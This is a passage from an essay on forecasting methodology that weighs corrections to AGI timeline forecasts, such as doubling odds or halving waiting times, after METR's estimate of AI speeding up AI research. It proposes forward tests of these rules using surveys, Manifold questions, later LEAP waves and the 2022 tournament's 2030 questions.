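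The size of this correction is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the evaluators analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. In the same calculation, an estimate of 1.1 gives 2048, 1.4 gives 2043 and 2.9 gives 2034. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the 2024 acceleration may have been weaker on tasks with answers that are harder to check.

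There is a reasonable case for a larger correction to forecasts that predate the news, such as the LEAP panel's from spring 2026. But the multiplier comes from new evidence about AI, not from forecasters' past errors, so no backtest supports it. It also goes out of date quickly. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that before 2029 a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all forecast that this would likely happen in 2027. Halving their new waiting times would count METR's evidence twice.

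Lifland and colleagues used several methods instead of a single multiplier. One kept only the simulated futures from their model that matched the speed-up METR had estimated, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 gave a later date. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do, a rule that moves dates earlier would be wrong even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

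### A forward test

A tester can check some of these assumptions by publishing several fixed rules now and scoring them on questions that are still open. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that live tests have not reliably reproduced most of the backtests behind claims that bots match the best human forecasters, which is a reason for caution about relying on backtests alone. The set should include a rule that moves forecasts in the unfashionable direction. The table applies six candidate rules to the LEAP experts' AGI forecast, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 and using straight lines between the stated dates.

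| Rule | Median date of AGI | Chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2050 | 25% |
| Logit shift of +0.30 | 2047 | 31% |
| Odds doubled | 2043 | 40% |
| Waits divided by 1.5 | 2042 | 40% |
| Waits halved | 2038 | 53% |
| Waits multiplied by 1.5 | 2062 | 17% |

The medians differ by up to 24 years, but nobody can score them for a long time, so the test has to use questions that resolve sooner. Three sets of such questions are available.

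AI Digest's 2026 survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. It closed on January 25, 2026 and its questions run to the end of the year, so results could be available within weeks. They can show whether the errors of one year's survey carry over to the next. But anyone who writes a rule in December 2026 has already seen most of the year, so the survey is a reasonably fair test only of rules whose parameters follow mechanically from earlier results, such as the average error in the 2025 survey. Even then, the tester chooses among those rules with hindsight.

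Some of the survey's questions may also change meaning. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies one of them, about an index that combines many benchmarks. If Epoch AI changes how it calculates the index, the person resolving the question may adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* can switch to a new set of tasks if METR releases a comparable one.

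Later LEAP waves will contain forecasts that nobody has made yet, so a tester can apply the frozen rules to them without hindsight. This also shows whether the rules still work on panelists who have seen their earlier misses. However, confirming the gain from doubling the odds needs about 300 independent questions. If each wave had five suitable ones, that would take five years, and longer if their outcomes moved together.

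Asking a panel the same question repeatedly provides some evidence about long-range forecasts before they resolve. If panellists use all the information they have, rises and falls in their probability of AGI by a fixed year, such as 2039, should average out to zero. If the probability keeps rising from wave to wave, the earlier forecasts were probably too low. A corrected date could still be wrong, because the whole panel could be moving towards a mistaken view.

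The 2022 tournament's 2030 questions have an eight-year horizon, much closer to that of the AGI forecasts. Besides the question about Bostrom, they cover the date of the first advanced AI, US spending on computer research and development, labour force participation and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. They can therefore show whether errors in benchmark forecasts extend to forecasts about general AI and the economy. A tester can fit a rule to the participants' errors on the questions that resolved by 2025 and apply it to the same people's forecasts for 2030, which holds the forecasters and the forecast date constant.

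The test will still be weak for small corrections. Doubling the odds on the Bostrom question raises the superforecasters' forecast from 1% to 2% and the experts' from 9% to 16.5%. Whether the answer is yes or no, the correction will barely change the accuracy of the superforecasters' forecast. The questions also share a resolution year, so one surge or slowdown in AI could decide several of them. The participants' views have changed since 2022, so a rule that works on their old forecasts may not work on their new ones.

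The tournament's climate questions can serve as a comparison. Participants expected too much progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture by 2024, and they also gave forecasts for 2030. If the 2030 forecasts are also too high, that would be evidence from outside AI that a short-range error can keep the same direction over eight years.
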